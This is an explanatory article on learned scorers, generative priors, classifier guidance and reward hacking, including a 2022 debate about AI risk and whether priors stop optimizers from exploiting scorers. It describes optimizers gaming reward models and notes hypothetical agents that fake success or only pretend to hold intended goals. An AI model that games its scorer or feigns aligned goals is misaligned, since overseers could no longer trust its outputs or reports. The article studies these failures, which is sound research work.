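# Generative priors and the exploitation of learned scorers

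## What is a learned scorer, and what is a generative prior?

A learned scorer is a machine-learning model that takes an output, such as an image, a paragraph of text or a robot's planned movement, and returns a number representing how good it is. Developers build scorers because an output's true quality is hard to measure and may require a person's judgement, a checked answer or a physical trial. A scorer is quick to run, so an optimizer can use it millions of times. But the optimizer can also raise the score with outputs that people would call worthless. This is exploiting the scorer, which researchers who work on language models usually call reward hacking.

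A generative prior is a model that has learned what real data look like. Engineers often pair it with a scorer. The scorer's ratings guide an optimizer toward higher-scoring outputs, and the prior makes unrealistic outputs unlikely. Whether this keeps the optimizer from exploiting the scorer depends on how the scorer fails and how engineers combine the two models.

### Scorers and where they fail

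The simplest scorer is an image classifier, a neural network that gives an image a probability for each label on a fixed list. Its probability for "cat" can be used to rate how cat-like the image is. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, needs no fixed list. It turns images and sentences into vectors, and its training pulled the vectors of matching images and captions together. The cosine of the angle between an image's vector and a sentence's vector therefore measures how well they match, for any image and any sentence.

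A reward model rates text. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and training fits a rating r so that the probability of preferring response A to response B is 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))), which is the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. A gap of 2 between two ratings corresponds to an 88% chance that people prefer the higher-rated response. Adding 10 to every rating changes none of these probabilities, so only gaps matter. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), notes that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Labelers also disagree with each other. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two studies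 in which pairs of annotators agreed only 68% and 72% of the time.

Training adjusts a scorer until its ratings are mostly right on the training data, and developers then test it on similar data. Neither step constrains its ratings of inputs unlike these data, and there are a great many such inputs. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, and nearly every such list looks like television static.

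Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how badly CLIP behaves on images unlike natural photographs. They started from random static and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise CLIP's similarity to a caption such as "a photo of a bedroom". Ordinary photographs score about 0.3 against a vague caption like this, and unmodified static scores about 0.25. The optimized images passed 0.6 and still looked like static to a person. A caption of random letters worked just as well. By one estimate, the images above the 0.6 threshold vary along more than 135,000 independent directions, compared with about 20 for natural photographs of one subject. A second estimator gave at least 3,450 directions, compared with 45.

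Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, bred images by mutation and selection, keeping those a classifier rated highest. Within 50 generations, a digit classifier was labelling unrecognizable images as particular digits with 99.99% confidence. A larger classifier, trained on 1.3 million photographs, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, only 45 of its 1,000 classes had yielded an image with 99% confidence. A search limited to regular patterns did far better, reaching a median confidence of 88% after 5,000 generations. Retraining the digit classifier to put the fooling images in their own class did not help much, because newly bred images fooled the retrained network, and this continued over many rounds.

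Images like these are adversarial examples, inputs made to get a wrong or extreme response from a model and that people judge differently from the model. In the best-known kind, a classifier correctly labels a photograph "panda", an attacker changes each pixel by an amount too small to see, and the classifier then labels it as some other animal. Researchers usually cap the change, often at 8/255 of the full brightness range per colour value. The change is easy to find because neural networks are differentiable, which is also why they are easy to train. Anyone who has the network can compute which way to move each pixel to raise a given rating. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* argues that a rating function that is almost always right on natural inputs is still unsafe for guiding an enormous search through unnatural ones.

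However, an exploit can be ordinary English rather than noise. For example, a reward model trained on hasty comparisons may rate a fluent, confident, wrong answer above a hesitant correct one. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes that high accuracy on held-out comparisons does not guarantee good behaviour from a model trained against the scorer.

### Generative models and typical outputs

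A generative model is a learned probability distribution over outputs, usually written p(x), from which a computer can draw new examples. A language model, for example, gives a probability to each next word or word fragment, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text. The base policy is the language model or robot controller before any optimization against a scorer.

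Most recent image generators are diffusion models. Training adds random noise to real images in small steps until only noise remains, and a network learns to reverse the steps. To do this, the network learns the gradient ∇ log p(x), the direction in which a noisy image should change to become more probable among noisy images with the same noise level. Statisticians call this gradient the score, which is unrelated to the ratings of a learned scorer. The network can learn the gradient without computing p(x). It learns to predict the clean image from a noisy one, and the predicted image minus the noisy one, divided by the variance of the noise, is the gradient. To generate an image, the computer starts from pure noise, moves a small way along the gradient, adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, and repeats until the image is clean.

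The fresh noise is there because the goal is to sample from a distribution rather than find its highest point. Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, contrasts optimization, which looks for one best point, with sampling, which has to reproduce a whole distribution. If half the data sit near one peak and half near another, an optimizer may return either peak and be correct, while a sampler must visit both about equally often.

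In high dimensions the two tasks differ more than intuition suggests, because the most probable single output can be one that the model practically never produces. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over images, centred on a uniform gray picture. The gray picture has the highest density, but none of the samples looks gray, because almost all the volume lies further from the centre. With d numbers per image, the samples land about √d standard deviations from the centre, or about 55 for a small colour image of 3,072 numbers. The shell where they fall is called the typical set. Real generative models behave similarly. A model trained on pictures of clothing gave an all-black image the highest density of any input tested, but was never observed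 generating one.

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, modified a diffusion sampler to seek the images with the highest density under the model. It produced blurry pictures and cartoon-like drawings, even though the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring a photograph of a face always raised its likelihood under the model. Across 1,344 face images with different amounts of blur, likelihood tracked compressed file size with a correlation of 97%, and images with less detail had higher likelihood. The artificial blur probably strengthens that correlation, but the direction is clear. An optimizer that only maximized p(x) would therefore produce blurry or simplified images. Staying close to the prior has to mean producing outputs in roughly the same proportions as the prior does, and measuring that requires comparing whole distributions.

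The usual measure is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler). For a new distribution q and a prior p it is the average, over outputs that q produces, of the logarithm of q(x)/p(x):

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x)·ln( q(x)/p(x) )

Suppose a language model answers a question plainly 90% of the time and with a joke 10% of the time, and after tuning it does each half of the time. The tuned model's divergence from the original is 0.5·ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and infinite if the tuned model can produce something to which the original gives no probability. It also depends on the order of the models, so swapping them in this example gives 0.37 nats.

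### One formula behind guidance and penalized training

A developer who wants highly rated outputs without straying far from the prior can multiply the probability of each output by the exponential of its rating:

p_λ(x) = p(x)·exp(λ·score(x)) / Z

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, and λ sets how strongly the rating counts. The result, called the tilted distribution, equals the prior at λ = 0. As λ grows without limit, it concentrates on the highest-rated outputs in the prior's support (the outputs the prior can produce). *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) states this limit for diffusion models.

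The exponential is less arbitrary than it looks. Take any distribution q, credit it with λ times its average rating, and charge it for its KL divergence from the prior. Lu proves in a few lines that

λ·(average score under q) − KL(q‖p) = ln Z − KL(q‖p_λ).

The term ln Z does not depend on q, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the left side is largest when q is the tilted distribution.

KL-penalized training, a standard way to tune language models against a reward model, maximizes this same quantity up to a scale factor. Its objective is the average rating minus β times the KL divergence from the base policy, where β = 1/λ. Korbak and colleagues derive the tilted distribution as the optimum and explain that, without the penalty, the best policy puts all of its probability on the single highest-rated text. This would happen even with a perfect scorer, and in practice it makes the output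 repetitive and less fluent. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) gives the same derivation for image generators tuned by reinforcement learning.

Guidance aims to sample from the tilted distribution without retraining the generator. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an image x given a label y is proportional to p(x)·p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the classifier's probability for the label. This is the tilted distribution with λ = 1 and log p(y|x) as the score. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the gradient that a diffusion model needs at each step is its own plus the classifier's. Classifier guidance adds the classifier's gradient, using a classifier trained on noisy images. Classifier-free guidance needs no classifier and estimates the added term as the difference between the generator's predictions with and without the label. Both methods multiply the added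 term by a guidance weight, and at any weight other than 1 they match the tilted distribution only approximately.

Best-of-n sampling is a cruder method that draws n outputs from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest rating. This also reweights the prior by an increasing function of the rating, close to the exponential one.

### A toy case

Imagine a generator with only three possible outputs. Under the prior an ordinary output has probability 0.8999, a good one 0.1 and an exploit 0.0001. The scorer rates them 1, 3 and 5. People would rate them 1, 3 and 0, so the scorer is right about everything except the exploit. The tilted distribution then looks like this:

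| λ | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Average score | Average true quality | KL from prior (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.01% | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 54.7% | 44.9% | 0.3% | 1.91 | 1.90 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 13.5% | 82.0% | 4.5% | 2.82 | 2.60 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 1.6% | 70.1% | 28.3% | 3.53 | 2.12 | 3.55 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 25.1% | 74.8% | 4.49 | 0.75 | 6.90 |

The average score rises in every row, but true quality rises only until λ is a little above 2 and then falls. Researchers call this later stage over-optimization, and it can't be detected from the score alone.

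The exploit overtakes the good output once λ times the gap in their scores exceeds the logarithm of how many times rarer the exploit is. Here the exploit is 1,000 times rarer and scores 2 points higher, so it overtakes at λ = ln(1000)/2, or about 3.45. Making it another hundred times rarer raises that value only to 5.76, because rarity counts through its logarithm, while the size of the scorer's mistake counts directly. If the scorer had rated the exploit 10 instead of 5, the exploit would have become the most likely output at λ ≈ 1.01, before the good output ever did.

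Best-of-n sampling goes through the same stages. With n = 100, it returns the good output 99% of the time and the exploit 1% of the time, and with n = 10,000 it returns the exploit 63% of the time. Only an output with exactly zero probability under the prior is impossible at every λ and every n, and a language model in its usual form gives every string of words a probability above zero.

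## Why would a generative prior stop an optimizer from exploiting a scorer?

In 2022, a disagreement about computer-generated faces divided people who work on AI risk over how much protection a prior gives. It grew out of a 2009 argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that human value is fragile. He thought that if a powerful system optimized for everything people want but ignored boredom, it might fill the future with one perfect moment, repeated over and over.

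Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, answered that Yudkowsky's example of leaving out boredom sets a whole component of value to zero, while a system trained on many examples is more likely to make small errors. She compared values to human faces, which are also "fragile" in his sense because a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face at all. Image generators nevertheless include the nose. She posted eight pictures, without picking the best, from This Person Does Not Exist, a website of computer-generated faces, and reported that almost none of the site's faces had obviously abnormal anatomy. She had once seen a face made of neon green goo, but guessed that developers could make such failures rare. In her view, a person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose.

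Her post also puts the argument in terms of a distance, d, between the goals a system acquires and the human goals in its training. The distance need not be zero, since people's values already differ, and it shrinks with more data. She thinks d may be very small unless training produces a system that only pretends to have the intended goals, in which case d could be almost anything.

Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, replied briefly. He accepted what he took to be her point, that AI systems can work out what a face is. But he said that if you ask such a system for the most facelike image possible, the result doesn't look much like a human face. Commenters on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, then argued at length about whether this was a fair test.

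### Two meanings of "most facelike"

One commenter took Soares to mean the most probable input to the generator. The website's generator, StyleGAN, turns a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve into a picture, so the most probable list is all zeros. The commenter posted the picture StyleGAN makes from that list, which is an ordinary face. The zeros give a good face because they lie in the middle of the inputs that StyleGAN has learned to turn into faces. The image with the highest density is a different one, which is blurry or cartoon-like.

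Soares's defenders instead meant freezing StyleGAN's discriminator and searching for the picture it rates highest. StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator alongside a discriminator, a classifier that rates how likely a picture is to be a real photograph. One defender, who hadn't run the experiment, predicted a result at least as strange as those of DeepDream, a 2015 Google technique that changes a picture to activate a classifier's neurons more strongly and tends to fill it with eyes and dogs. The static that CLIP rated twice as high as real photographs makes the prediction believable, though CLIP is not a face discriminator.

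The central sample and the scorer's maximum can be far apart even when the classifier is the best possible. Suppose a single measurement x separates pictures of faces from other pictures. Faces cluster around x = 2 and everything else around x = −2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the two kinds are equally common. The best possible classifier then gives log-odds of 4x in favour of a face. At x = 2, that is a 99.97% probability. At x = 10 the log-odds are 40, but fewer than one face in a quadrillion lies that far out. The log-odds measure how much better "face" explains a picture than "something else" does, and they keep growing beyond the range where faces are found.

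A prior fixes the problem in this example. Multiplying the prior, half faces and half other pictures, by the classifier's probability for "face" gives exactly the cluster around 2. But the choice of score still matters. Tilting the same prior by the log-odds, with λ = 1, moves the cluster from 2 to 6, where only about three faces in 100,000 would lie. A log-probability can't rise above zero, so it barely changes once the classifier is confident. Log-odds have no upper limit, and reward-model ratings usually don't either.

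### Sampling against maximizing

The most persistent defender of the face analogy in the threads argued from sampling. A diffusion model draws from the distribution of images that fit a description rather than searching for maximum "faciness", so it needs both a model of realistic images and a scorer that recognizes the right ones. A good essay would likewise be a sample from the distribution of good essays. According to this commenter, engineers can put any amount of computing into the sampler, the generator's training or the classifier's training without producing a grotesque face. People could search for the image that the discriminator scores highest, but they only do so when they want something horrifying.

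AI agents could also work this way. A diffusion planner is a generator trained on trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, and a second model steers it toward trajectories with good outcomes. An unrealistic plan, like a grotesque face in image generation, would simply fail. This commenter was more worried about pairing a strong generator with a scorer too weak to tell good plans from bad ones. That could produce a realistic but bad plan, just as an image generator could produce a realistic picture of a corpse when you asked for a happy person.

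Soares's defenders said that a face generator and a value function do different jobs. A face generator only has to reproduce typical faces, but an agent uses a value function to search for outcomes that it rates highly, so the value function has to stay accurate on whatever the search finds. This is much harder than being accurate on the training data. One of them added that people avoid maximizing a discriminator because they know it fails. Also, a system that only samples what people would do is limited to plans that people would think of, and it repeats their mistakes. The other side answered that a planner can learn from simulated trajectories as well as from human ones.

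Much of this disagreement arises because people use "more optimization" to mean two different things. Extra denoising steps or a better generator bring the samples closer to a tilted distribution with a fixed λ. Raising λ, or raising n in best-of-n sampling, changes which distribution the samples come from. The claim that a diffusion model never maximizes faciness, however much compute it uses, holds in the first case but not the second, because at large λ the tilted distribution collapses onto the highest-rated outputs. The analogy's defender conceded something close to this, writing that if you increase the scorer's weight in a diffusion planner, the trajectories score higher and become less realistic.

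Soares's reply also doesn't address a narrower claim. Another commenter pointed out that the original post was about whether learned models leave out something important, and that it didn't say face classifiers can withstand attack. The commenter doubted that alignment requires scorers that robust. Others thought the analogy missed the problem because they expected a highly capable AI to learn human values anyway, and worried instead that it wouldn't act on them.

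Grace's post gives a separate reason to doubt that developers would turn optimization up very far. If strong maximizers cause disasters when their goals are slightly wrong, weaker ones should cause smaller mishaps, and buyers would favour systems that optimize less. She notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. Her argument seems right for mishaps that the buyer notices, but it is weaker for over-optimization, which a buyer who watches only the score will miss.

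### The price of staying typical

Even a defender of Soares agreed that a prior keeps images realistic and that removing it produces nightmares, but objected that the prior does this by trading quality for typicality. The departure from typicality can be measured as KL divergence from the prior, which is exactly ln(1/P) nats when the prior is restricted to a set of outputs with total probability P. Writing only essays from the best 1% of the base policy's output requires 4.6 nats. Writing only essays as good as the best one in a billion requires 20.7, and a KL limit that allows this also allows any exploit that turns up once in a billion samples.

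Faces are easy to generate because ordinary image collections contain many of them. To separate the effect of the prior from the ability of the scorer, the commenter considered a diffusion model trained on all images except those containing faces, then steered toward faces with classifier guidance. The commenter predicted that getting good faces that aren't weird and nightmarish this way would be very fiddly or impossible.

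The tilted distribution shows why this might be so. The numbers below are invented:

| Kind of image | Score for "face" | Probability if faces were in the training data | Probability if they were not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture without a face | 0 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 |
| Wall socket that resembles a face | 7 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Real face | 10 | 10⁻² | 10⁻³⁰ |
| Static that fools the scorer | 20 | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |

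With faces in the training data, real faces are the most likely kind of image from λ ≈ 0.46 until static overtakes them at λ ≈ 22.6, so a good setting is easy to find. Without faces in the training data, sockets become the most likely at λ ≈ 2, and static overtakes them at λ ≈ 16.7. No value of λ makes real faces the most likely, even though the scorer rates them above sockets and the prior makes them far more probable than static.

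The result depends heavily on the 10⁻³⁰ probability for human faces. If the generator had learned enough from animal heads, skin and statues to give human faces a probability of 10⁻²⁰, they would lead for λ between about 10.7 and 18.4. Guidance would then be possible, though λ would need careful tuning. The prediction therefore depends partly on how well generators extrapolate, which also affects whether optimization anchored to human data can do better than that data.

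The commenter thought the trade would be fatal for an agent. Most good futures probably look strange from the present, so a penalty on strange outcomes rules many of them out. An agent with an imperfect model of the world also has to apply the penalty to plans instead of outcomes, so it can't do anything too different from what people have done before. The reply was that a planner can retrain on its own simulated trajectories and gradually learn new things, and that people plan for strange futures without much difficulty. Retraining widens the range of plans that count as typical, but it also changes the prior, so a plan close to the retrained prior may no longer be close to the human data.

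Two more objections apply even if a prior works as intended. First, an agent might find it easier to build something that only looks like success than to do a difficult task, even if perfectly diligent human labellers replaced the learned scorer. Second, some dangerous actions are typical of people. Another commenter mentioned quantilizers, a proposed kind of agent that picks at random from the better-rated part of a human-like distribution of actions. A prior over human actions would not rule out "build a powerful optimizer", because a person might well try it.

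### What each side expects

Put as predictions, the two positions overlap more than the tone of the threads suggests:

| Change | Defenders of the face analogy | Defenders of Soares's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize an image against a fixed scorer with no prior | Unrealistic images | Unrealistic images |
| Improve the generator or the sampler, with the same weight on the scorer | More realistic images | Good imitation of the training data, and nothing beyond it |
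| Put more weight on the scorer | Higher scores and less realism, which developers can manage by choosing the weight and improving the scorer | Growing exploitation as the search moves away from the training data |
| Keep training the generator against a frozen scorer | An unfair test, because developers can retrain the scorer too | Strange images that the scorer rates highly |
| Guide a generator toward something missing from its training data | Novel results after retraining, at least for planners | Poor or nightmarish results |

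The third row is the easiest to check with existing image generators, because an engineer can raise the guidance weight in small steps. Neither side said how far the weight could rise before the pictures got worse. The fourth row depends on whether a retrained scorer can keep up with the generator. A scorer that is harder to fool might need less help from the prior.

The two sides also disagreed about how hard scoring is. The analogy's defender noted that image classifiers reached superhuman accuracy long before generators could make realistic pictures, and took this as a sign that recognizing good plans will be easier than producing them. However, that accuracy was measured on photographs rather than on images found by an optimizer.

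## Does classifier guidance improve images or fool the classifier?

Classifier guidance adds a classifier's gradient to every step of image generation. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) introduced the method at large scale. Attackers use the same kind of gradient to make adversarial examples, and a textbook, *Generative Models* (2026), calls the added term the "adversarial gradient". A guided image that the classifier rates highly could therefore be a good picture of the requested subject or a bad picture that the classifier gets wrong.

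### The update at each step

At each denoising step, call the current noisy image x_{t+1} and the next, slightly cleaner one x_t. The diffusion model predicts a mean image μ and a variance Σ, and the sampler draws x_t from the bell curve with that mean and variance. To steer toward a label y, the sampler needs the distribution of x_t given both the current image and the label. Bayes' rule gives

p(x_t | x_{t+1}, y) = Z·p(x_t | x_{t+1})·p(y | x_t)

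where Z is a constant. The classifier only has to look at x_t, because x_{t+1} is just x_t with more noise and contains no further information about the label.

Sampling from this product exactly is impractical because p(y | x_t) is a neural network. But when the steps are small, x_t lands close to μ, and over a short distance the classifier's log-probability is nearly a straight line:

log p(y | x_t) ≈ log p(y | μ) + (x_t − μ)·g

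Here g is the gradient of the log-probability. The logarithm of the bell curve is −(x_t − μ)²/(2Σ) plus a constant. Adding the straight line and completing the square gives −(x_t − μ − Σg)²/(2Σ) plus another constant, which is the same bell curve with its mean moved by Σg. Each guided step is therefore simple:

1. The diffusion model computes μ and Σ from the current image.
2. The classifier computes g for the requested label.
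3. The sampler draws the next image from a bell curve with mean μ + s·Σg and variance Σ.

Here s is the guidance weight. Suppose one colour value has a predicted mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and g is 10. The classifier moves the mean by 0.004, a fifth of a standard deviation, at s = 1, and by 0.04, two standard deviations, at s = 10. Some samplers add no fresh noise, so they have no Σ to multiply by. For these, Dhariwal and Nichol subtract a multiple of the classifier's gradient from the diffusion model's noise prediction.

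Multiplying the gradient by s is the same as raising the classifier's probability to the power s, so the target becomes p(x)·p(y|x)^s. This is the tilted distribution with λ = s and log p(y|x) as the score. If the prior makes two images equally likely and the classifier rates one 90% and the other 50%, the sampler should favour the first by 1.8 to 1 at s = 1 and by about 357 to 1 at s = 10. If the ratings are 99.99% and 99%, the preference is only 1.1 to 1 even at s = 10, because log-probability barely changes near certainty.

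### Why the classifier needs noisy training images

For most of the sampling process, the image is largely noise. A classifier trained only on clean photographs has no training data like this, so its gradients on such images are unconstrained. Dhariwal and Nichol therefore trained their classifier on noisy versions of the photographs in ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled images in 1,000 classes, using the same noise as in the diffusion model's training. They also gave the classifier the noise level as an input and cropped the images at random to reduce overfitting.

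Training on noisy images also teaches the classifier the probability needed for Bayes' rule. For a noisy image, this is the average class probability over all the clean images that could have produced it. If a noisy image is equally likely to show a corgi or a fox, the probability of "corgi" is 50%.

This average also explains why guidance only approximates the tilted distribution at weights other than 1. For the ambiguous blur at s = 10, exact tilting would raise each clean image's probability to the tenth power (1 for the corgi, 0 for the fox) and then average the results, giving 0.5. Guidance averages first and then takes the tenth power, giving about 0.001, so it steers away from ambiguous noisy images much more strongly than exact tilting would.

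### What Dhariwal and Nichol found

They measured image quality in four ways, all of which rely on image-recognition networks. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares generated and real images through the internal features of Inception-V3, an image classifier, and a lower score is better. The Inception Score is high when the same network confidently assigns each image to one class and the images cover many classes. Precision is the fraction of generated images that fall in the region occupied by real ones. Recall, which measures diversity, is the fraction of real images that fall in the region occupied by generated ones.

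They tested an unconditional diffusion model, trained without labels, and a class-conditional model, which receives the label as an input even without guidance. These are the results for ImageNet images of 256 by 256 pixels:

| Diffusion model | Guidance weight | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | none | 26.21 | 39.70 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Unconditional | 1 | 33.03 | 32.92 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
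| Unconditional | 10 | 12.00 | 95.41 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Class-conditional | none | 10.94 | 100.98 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Class-conditional | 1 | 4.59 | 186.70 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Class-conditional | 10 | 9.11 | 283.92 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

With the unconditional model, guidance at weight 1 gave a worse FID than no guidance, even though Bayes' rule makes 1 the correct weight. The classifier assigned the finished images about a 50% probability of belonging to the requested class, but Dhariwal and Nichol looked at the images and found that they didn't match that class. The classifier overrated the samples it had guided, which is a mild form of exploitation.

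At weight 10, the classifier's probabilities rose to nearly 100%, and images guided toward "Pembroke Welsh corgi" looked like corgis. If guidance mainly worked by fooling the classifier, raising the weight should have made the images match their intended classes less well. Dhariwal and Nichol concluded that they could raise the weight tenfold without producing adversarial examples. This is good evidence that a noise-trained classifier and a diffusion prior can work together over a useful range of weights, but they judged the match by inspecting the samples themselves, without independent raters.

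Guidance also reduced diversity, as recall fell from 0.63 to 0.44 for the unconditional model and from 0.63 to 0.32 for the conditional one. At weight 10, the unconditional model's FID more than halved, but a variant of FID that uses spatial features from the same network, and so responds more to the layout of an image, worsened from 6.35 to 10.40.

The paper's title refers to the comparison with GANs, which had the best results on most image benchmarks at the time. At 256 pixels, the guided model had an FID of 4.59, against 6.95 for BigGAN-deep, the leading GAN, and recall of 0.52 against 0.28. BigGAN-deep had slightly higher precision, at 0.87 against 0.82.

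### Could the metrics be fooled too?

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, pointed out that classifier guidance can be read as a gradient-based attack on an image classifier. FID and the Inception Score are also computed with an image classifier, so guidance might improve these scores "simply because it is adversarial against such classifiers". They also noted that following a classifier's gradient resembles GAN training, and GANs already did well on these metrics.

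The guiding classifier and Inception-V3 are different networks, but both learned from ImageNet labels, and adversarial examples made for one network often work on another. The Inception Score is more vulnerable to such examples than FID because it rewards confident classification. FID is harder to improve this way because images with extreme features would be far from the real ones. In the table above, the conditional model's FID gets worse between guidance weights 1 and 10, while its Inception Score keeps rising.

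Human ratings would be the most direct way to tell real gains from fooled metrics, because people don't share a network's blind spots. A metric from an unrelated network would also help, especially if that network were trained on different data for a different task. If guidance raised the guiding classifier's rating and the Inception Score but not human ratings, the gain would be mostly an artefact.

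Ho and Salimans addressed the worry that guidance fools the classifier by building classifier-free guidance, which never uses a classifier's gradient. They found a similar trade-off between FID and Inception Score. On 128-pixel ImageNet images their best FID was 2.43, against 2.97 for Dhariwal and Nichol's guided model. So a generator can reach these scores without attacking a classifier.

This makes the fooling explanation less likely, but it doesn't measure how much of classifier guidance's own gain was real. Ho and Salimans relied on FID and the Inception Score, the metrics under suspicion, and reported no human ratings. They also argued that their method can't be an attack on a hidden classifier, because the difference between two neural networks' predictions is not generally the gradient of any function. If the predictions were perfect, though, the difference would be the gradient of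 the classifier that Bayes' rule derives from the generator. Their argument therefore rules out a literal attack on an external classifier, but it doesn't show that this implied classifier is free of errors.

### Guidance from an ordinary classifier

Training a noise-aware classifier for every new goal takes a lot of compute, but many networks trained on clean images are already available online. Training-free guidance uses these networks directly. At each step, the diffusion model predicts the clean image from the noisy one, one of these networks scores the prediction, and backpropagation through both networks gives the gradient of the score with respect to the noisy image.

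*Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) explains the error in this shortcut. The correct guidance term averages the exponentiated score over all the clean images that might lie under the noise, but training-free guidance scores only the average of those images. Early in sampling, that average is a blur that may resemble none of them.

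They also proved that, under smoothness assumptions, each gradient step reduces the classifier's loss by a fixed fraction, and that this reduction outpaces the changes from denoising when the steps are fine enough. In an experiment, they guided an ImageNet diffusion model toward "indigo bird" with ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on clean images. The loss oscillated at first and then fell quickly, as the analysis predicted. But it also fell to a low level in a run where the guidance failed, which shows that guidance can exploit the classifier even with a diffusion prior in place.

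Shen and colleagues attribute the failure to the steepness of ordinary classifiers. Adversarial examples occur where a classifier's output changes a lot over a small distance. Averaging a loss whose absolute value never exceeds C over random noise with standard deviation σ limits its slope to about 0.8·C/σ, however jagged the original loss was. A classifier trained on noisy images learns something like this average, so it should be smoother and harder to exploit.

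The bound is loose. Changing every colour value of a 256-pixel image by 8/255, the usual cap for adversarial examples, moves the image a total distance of about 14 when values run from 0 to 1. Even with σ = 1, the bound allows the loss to change by 11·C over that distance, which is more than its whole range. The bound also grows without limit as σ approaches zero, which is when the sampler settles the fine detail. It requires a bounded loss as well, and the usual classifier loss, −log p, has no upper limit. The proof therefore gives a reason to expect noise-trained classifiers to be smoother, but it doesn't rule out invisible exploits.

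The pictures are more persuasive. Shen and colleagues started from random backgrounds and followed each classifier's gradient for 1,000 steps, without a diffusion model. For the classes "cock" and "goldfinch", the noise-trained classifier produced images that resembled the birds, while ResNet-50 produced nothing recognizable. A classifier trained to resist adversarial attacks produced the most vivid images. When they averaged ResNet-50's gradient over ten copies of the image altered by random shifts, resizing, colour changes and cut-out patches, the bird's colour and shape began to emerge. This comparison covers only a few images, but it isolates the effect of the classifier's gradients because no diffusion prior could correct them.

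Shen and colleagues then added this averaging, together with a better rule for choosing step sizes, to an existing training-free method. To reduce the chance of rewarding adversarial images, they guided with one CLIP model and scored the results with a larger one. The score rose from 25.9 to 27.7. However, the two CLIP models are more similar than would be ideal for this test, and the two changes were tested together. In a separate experiment on human motion, which used a simple formula instead of a neural scorer, the new step rule improved control without the averaging. Some of the gain on images may therefore have nothing to do with adversarial gradients. Shen and colleagues say that these gradients can't be fully eliminated without additional training.

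Guidance from an ordinary classifier can also fail without fooling the classifier. *GradCheck* (2024) compared guidance from a robust classifier, one whose outputs change little when its input is perturbed, with guidance from a non-robust one. It measured accuracy as the share of images that the guiding classifier assigns to the requested class, so accuracy can't detect fooling. The robust classifier scored over 80 percentage points higher, with an FID about 100 points lower. The non-robust classifier's gradients changed direction so much between steps that guidance didn't even reliably raise that classifier's own rating of the images. Smoothing the gradients over time steadied them but left the results almost unchanged. Combining the smoothing with ratings of the predicted clean image raised accuracy to almost 86% and cut FID to about 24, better than the robust classifier achieved without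 these changes. Robustness can also help when the guiding classifier is trained on noisy images. On small CIFAR-10 images, *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports a better FID with a robust classifier than with an ordinary one at every guidance weight tested.

### Searching inside the generator

Another way to combine the two models is to leave the generator's steps unchanged and search over its inputs. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) did this in *DiG-IN* with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. They used a sampler that adds no fresh noise, so the final image depends only on the starting noise and the text signals fed in at each step. They computed how a classifier's output changes with these inputs, through the entire generation process, and adjusted the inputs to raise that output.

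The optimizer can then only return images that Stable Diffusion can produce. This is a weaker constraint than a KL penalty, because the basic objective does not penalize unlikely starting noise or strange text signals. Augustin and colleagues used only 15 or 20 optimization steps in the settings they list, which also limits how far the inputs drift.

In one comparison on single neurons of an image classifier, a pixel-level search reached higher activations than a search through Stable Diffusion, but its images contained mostly artificial patterns. The Stable Diffusion search produced images that people could interpret. For a neuron linked to the class "fiddler crab", raising the activation added sand to the background and lowering it removed the sand.

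Augustin and colleagues also ran a user study, the kind of evidence missing from the earlier guidance work. Participants judged images that the method had edited to make a classifier see a different class:

| Participants' judgement | DiG-IN | Earlier diffusion method |
|---|---|---|
| The image is realistic | 76.0% | 40.4% |
| It shows meaningful features of the new class | 81.3% | 63.7% |
| It changes mainly the object | 89.1% | 73.8% |
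| Preferred overall | 59.5% | 18.1% |

The remaining 22.5% of overall judgements were ties. The earlier method also used a diffusion model, along with a classifier trained to resist attacks, so the study compares two ways of using a prior and doesn't test a method without one. It does show that raising an ordinary classifier's rating for a class can produce changes that most people recognize as that class.

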